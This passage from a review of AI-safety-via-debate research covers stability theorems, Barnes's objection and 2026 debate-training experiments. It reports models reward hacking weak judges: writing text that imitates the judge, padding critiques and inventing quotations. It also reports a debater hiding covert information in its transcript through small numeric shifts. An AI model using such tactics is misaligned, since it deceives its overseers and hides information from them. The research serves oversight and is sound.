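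The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if raising each claim's chance of error to at most ε overturns the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The 50-step proof has a ρ of 50. A claim that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion can be far more stable. If 66 of them support it, 17 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To reject the conclusion, Bob would have to give the 66 papers an average chance of error of 17/66, or about 26 percent, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support it, one mistake is enough and ρ is 50 again.

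*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theorem, correcting the original, which defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. An honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive average score if she has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up in it. Against a dishonest Alice, there is always a Bob who keeps her average gain from wrong answers close to zero, using more computation than she does. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at once. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so the theorem is useful only for splits into a few parts.

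Under this protocol, a false argument fails whether or not it is stable, but a correct argument also fails if Alice can't find a stable version of it. Obfuscation therefore makes debate less useful but not less safe. The July 2026 revision still uses factoring as its example of a problem that neither debater can solve efficiently.

### Barnes's reply

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

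She argued that judges could always have protected themselves by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty described in 2020 was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are also long and fragile. She didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples, because it rejects both kinds. It excludes any argument in which small errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

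She saw two ways the problem might still go away. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because whatever debaters know usually has a short, stable justification. Her own honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, somebody might design a protocol that reveals whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be.

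Irving agreed. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments. They could prove that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but a judge also has to recognise whether the evidence is independent. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, thought the result should still change many people's minds if they had believed that obfuscation let liars win. The result does count against that belief, but Barnes had never quite claimed it.

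### A barrier with a proof

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If her argument is too sensitive to errors, Bob shows this and she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part.

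In the example of the 66 supporting papers, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so Bob has at least a 26 percent chance of picking a false one. With five levels of splitting and a ρ of 4 at each, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the lie in each debate, so about 4,700 debates give a 99 percent chance of catching it. Checking everything, with 99 parts at each level, would instead mean judging 9.5 billion claims.

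Honesty is now each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob's strategy in the earlier protocol depended on Alice's. The guarantee also holds for every question rather than on average.

Li and colleagues then proved that nobody can do much better. If Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, and ρ is at least 4 at each of five levels, they need on the order of 4^5, or 1,024, queries to test the argument reliably. When every step has to be true, ρ equals the number of steps, and debate saves nothing over reading everything. Barnes and Christiano had informally reached much the same conclusion. They thought people could trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. Part of the obfuscation problem is now an impossibility theorem,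 whose main premise is that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues say that progress beyond this class of problems requires dropping that premise, though they doubt that anyone can read human judgement like computer code.

Other theorists have questioned what debate achieves even when honesty wins. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that there are usually many honest ways to win, and a debater can choose among them to serve another aim. For example, a debater defending a new drug could cite only the sound studies that also make a rival company look bad.

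Their mathematical example uses doubly-efficient debate, where Alice's reported percentages only have to be close to the truth. When K is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, so she can report 75.1 percent instead of 75 without losing. By shifting her reports slightly up or down throughout a debate, she can encode information in the transcript about something the judge never asked about, and she can encode more of it in a longer debate. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits the tactic but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

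Most of these theorems also assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides, but during training they have to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while two that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes when the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force them to make mistakes in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the long-run error rate needn't exceed the share of wrong labels.

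### Training with a critic

The early experiments with language debates gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped in those where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently in those where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In most of these experiments, the debaters weren't trained to win.

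A Google DeepMind team has now tested debate as a training method, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They used competition-style maths problems, with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as the student and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary setup, Alice writes a solution, the judge gives eight independent verdicts, and her reward is the share that call her answer correct. In the debate setup, Bob writes a short critique before the judge gives its verdicts, and he receives the rest of the reward. The same network plays both Alice and Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

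Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by writing passages that looked like they came from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, she did this about 90 percent of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about equally reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability matters more than the small two-point gain because, on tasks without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy collapsed.

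In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will hack the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words worked, although they may also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, Bob learned to find fault with nearly everything, because the reward depended on it.

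When the team weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations. Letting Alice reply to his critique made the judge more reliable with this weaker judge, but made no difference with the normal one.

### When a critique helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined the judge's verdicts without training any models. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and in the debate version a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

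| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

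In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of verifying it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, developers can easily measure whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

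Carro and colleagues compared AI and human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In total, 507 people took part in five experiments, and about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

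In the main experiment, 41.3 percent of people chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. In another experiment, a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Irving and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2018, in case single judges proved too attached to their beliefs.

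Most weaker AI judges did not improve by a comparable amount. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. AI judges start with much more knowledge than most people, so a debate can correct fewer wrong answers and has more right answers to overturn. This is awkward for developers, who would prefer AI judges because they are much cheaper.

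The direction of the human result is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not far above a coin toss. In her exchange with Irving, Barnes had asked for experiments with well-trained judges that test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. None of the 2026 experiments meets that standard.

### What the objection did to the proposal

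The 2020 result ended the hope that two ordinary AI systems could settle enormous arguments by following one path through them. For the next step, Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would teach them more than further human debates. They had also begun working on ways to trust what a model learns from data without a step-by-step justification.

Theorists who continued working on debate tried to overcome the objection. Doubly-efficient debate gave up splitting arguments, and prover-estimator debate brought splitting back with a safeguard. Each attempt made the objection more precise. Barnes and Christiano had already exempted long arguments that stay correct unless many steps fail. By late 2026 theorists could measure how well an argument withstands failed steps, and could prove how much checking a fragile argument needs if human judgement is treated as a black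 box. The objection still applies to questions where every known argument is both long and fragile.

No one yet knows how many important questions are like that. The 2026 experiments hardly tested obfuscation, because they used one critique or a few short turns and never split an argument into a large tree. Their debaters could win more easily by exploiting the judge. Irving has said that follow-up experiments in general were too small to detect obfuscation.
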